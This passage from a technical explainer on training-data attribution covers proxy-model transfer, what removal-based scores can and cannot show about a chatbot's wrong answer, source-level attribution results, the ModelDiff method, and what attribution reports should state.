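A proxy can be informative about a task even if it performs badly on it. On HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, some proxies did no better than guessing, but their losses still followed the large model's. This is possible because a model can give the right answer more probability without making it the top choice. The agreement was weaker for individual test items, especially on SQuAD.

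Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores carry over from small models to large ones. They computed TRAK scores from image classifiers of different widths, using eight models of each width, and compared the predictions with retraining results for the widest. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even for proxies 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the proxies were more than 1,000 times smaller. These results are encouraging, but a score of 0.21 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the unexplained variation could include large differences between small and large models. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that better attribution methods might transfer differently.

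Small proxies worked less well for choosing the 760-million-weight model's training text. Text chosen with any of the proxies gave better results than random text, but the advantage began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter as much computation as the large model.

All of this is evidence about training procedures, not about one large model. A 57-million-weight model and a 760-million-weight model can't start from the same initial weights, so the small model's run-specific effects differ from the large one's. Switching data sets also changes the loss far more than removing one document does. Suppose ten data sets give losses spread between 3 and 4, and the seed moves each loss by about 0.01. A proxy could predict the large model's losses with a correlation of 0.99 and still be useless for estimating the effect of a document whose removal changes the loss by 0.005. In Lee and colleagues'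 experiments, the scores of single blocks didn't carry over even between runs of the same size.

Proxies are therefore useful for choosing data sources for the next large model, but they can't show which document led an existing model to give a particular answer.

### What a score does and doesn't support

Suppose a company's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a certain battery is safe to charge below freezing, and attribution traces the answer to a forum post in the training data. The measurement is the loss on that answer, so a rise means the model is less likely to give it. The results below are invented.

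| Result of removing the post | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Run-specific effect: the loss rises by 0.7 | "Without the post, and with everything else in its training unchanged, this chatbot would have been about half as likely to give the answer." | "If we delete the post and retrain, the fault will go away." |
| Mean effect: the loss rises by 0.1 | "Deleting the post raises the loss on this answer by 0.1 on average over training runs." | "This post is why our chatbot gave the answer." |
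| Distributional effect: the share of runs that produce a faulty chatbot falls from 30% to 10% | "Our next chatbot is less likely to have this fault if we delete the post." | "Our current chatbot would not have had the fault without the post." |

(A rise of 0.7 nats multiplies the answer's probability by e⁻⁰·⁷, which is about 0.5.)

The distributional result limits what could be true of the current chatbot. Out of 100 seeds, 30 produce a faulty chatbot with the post and 10 without it. At most 10 of the original 30 would still be faulty without the post, so at least two thirds would be fine. Training with more seeds would make these percentages more precise, but wouldn't show whether the company's chatbot is in that two thirds.

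None of these results shows that the chatbot copied the claim from the post. The post might instead matter because it repeats the battery's name in the same kind of sentence. Park and colleagues found that models can learn facts from texts that don't state them. A score near zero doesn't rule out the post as a source either, because another website may have reprinted it.

### Examples or sources?

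Because training examples can substitute for each other, it often makes sense to ask about the effect of a whole source, such as a website, an author or a type of document. Gunn gives the example of a model that was trained on an artist's work and later produces an output resembling it. The question is how likely the model would have been to produce that output if it had been trained without any of the artist's work, and adding up the scores for individual pictures may not answer it.

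Source-level results may also be more repeatable. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small model that makes predictions from tables of data and was trained on 5,000 artificial prediction tasks. The program that generated these tasks recorded how it made each one, including whether it removed some values or added a shortcut, a misleading clue to the answer. Bouadi and colleagues scored every task for its effect on the model's average performance on 22 real data sets, then compared the rankings from different seeds and checkpoints, first for single tasks and then for the mechanisms that generated them.

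The last column of the table shows how much further performance dropped after retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tasks than after retraining without random tasks. Performance here is ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

| Method | Stability by task | Stability by mechanism | Extra drop in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
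| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.005 |

Grouping the tasks by mechanism made every method's rankings only slightly more stable. If the differences between rankings came from independent noise in each task's score, averaging over hundreds of tasks should have removed nearly all of it. Either the average scores of the mechanisms were too close together to rank reliably, or the runs disagreed about whole mechanisms.

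The task rankings were also much more stable than Lee and colleagues' block rankings, whose correlation across seeds was at most 0.08. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Bouadi and colleagues averaged over many data sets and some of their comparisons were between checkpoints, which can share much of their training.

A stable method is also not necessarily accurate. The similarity method had a stability of 0.70, but removing the tasks it ranked highest did less harm than removing random ones. The influence function did better, particularly when fewer tasks were removed. Removing its top 5% of tasks lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013, while random removals lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004. This evidence is moderate because there were only four random removals for comparison.

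Knowing which source an influential task came from doesn't establish that source's effect. When Bouadi and colleagues asked which tasks made the model rely on shortcuts, tasks containing shortcuts were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole collection, and 1.60 times as common in the influence function's. But when they removed only shortcut tasks, the influence function's choices did more harm than TracIn's, exceeding random removal by 0.030 compared with 0.023. The influence function was therefore better at finding the tasks that mattered, even though fewer of its top 5% contained shortcuts.

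A claim about a source therefore needs a retraining test that removes the source, like Lee and colleagues' deletions of whole families.

### Comparing two training procedures

Attributions can also show how two training procedures use the same data differently. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, compare procedures A and B in five steps:

1. Fit a datamodel for every test example under each procedure. Each datamodel is a list with one number per training example. Scale every list to length 1.
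2. From each of A's lists, subtract the part that points in the same direction as B's list for the same test example. If A's list is (0.6, 0.8) and B's is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 0.8), so the second training example matters only under A.
3. Look for patterns in the remainders with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most. Each direction is a weighted combination of training examples that matters more under A than under B.
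4. Find the test examples that match a direction most closely, and look for a feature they share.
5. Add that feature to other images, and compare how the predictions of A's and B's models change.

Shah and colleagues first compared training with and without data augmentation, on photographs of animals. One direction led to pictures of spiders on webs. The researchers then laid a faint web over other images. This raised confidence that the picture showed a spider by 11 percentage points in models trained with augmentation and by 1 point in models trained without it. Augmentation had raised accuracy from 81% to 89%, but it also made the models rely more on webs.

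In another comparison, on pictures of land birds and water birds, a yellow patch raised confidence in "land bird" by 12 points in models trained from scratch and slightly lowered it in pre-trained models. Pre-trained models could still be misled, since human faces in the background raised their confidence in "land bird" by up to 4 points but had no significant effect on models trained from scratch. A smaller change to the training procedure, using a lower learning rate and larger batches, made CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "truck" from a pattern of rectangles.

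The last step is the strongest part of the method because it tests the suspected difference directly on trained models. Even quite inaccurate datamodels could lead to a feature that passes the test. But the method depends on someone spotting the shared feature, and it may miss important differences. Because datamodels average over seeds, the results describe the two procedures' typical models and can't explain why two particular models disagree.

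ModelDiff needs two full sets of datamodels, which takes a lot of compute. Shah and colleagues got similar results with a tenth as many trained models. They also found similar directions using only test examples on which the two procedures made the same predictions, where comparing predictions alone would show no difference.

### What to report

Readers can't tell from a list of influential documents which question it answers or how far to trust it. An attribution report should state:

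- **The target.** Give the query, the measurement and the meaning of a positive score, and state whether the effect is run-specific, mean or distributional. For a run-specific effect, explain what happened to the removed data's places in the batches.
- **The seeds.** Give the number of seeds behind the scores and behind the retraining, and list what they varied. Ten seeds for fine-tuning don't cover differences that arise in pre-training.
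- **The removal size.** State how much data the tests removed, and whether they removed it at random, by score or by source.
- **The validation.** Give the number of retrained models, the score before and after any correction for noise, and the result of retraining without the data that the report names.

For the battery answer, a report could read:

> Using MAGIC with the original training seed, we estimated that setting one forum post's data weight to zero, with the batches unchanged, would raise our current chatbot's loss on the faulty answer by 0.7. In 100 retrainings with the same seed, each without a random 1% of the data, the LDS for this answer was 0.93. When we removed only this post and retrained, the loss rose by 0.6. We have not tested other seeds, so we don't know whether deleting the post would prevent the fault in our next model.
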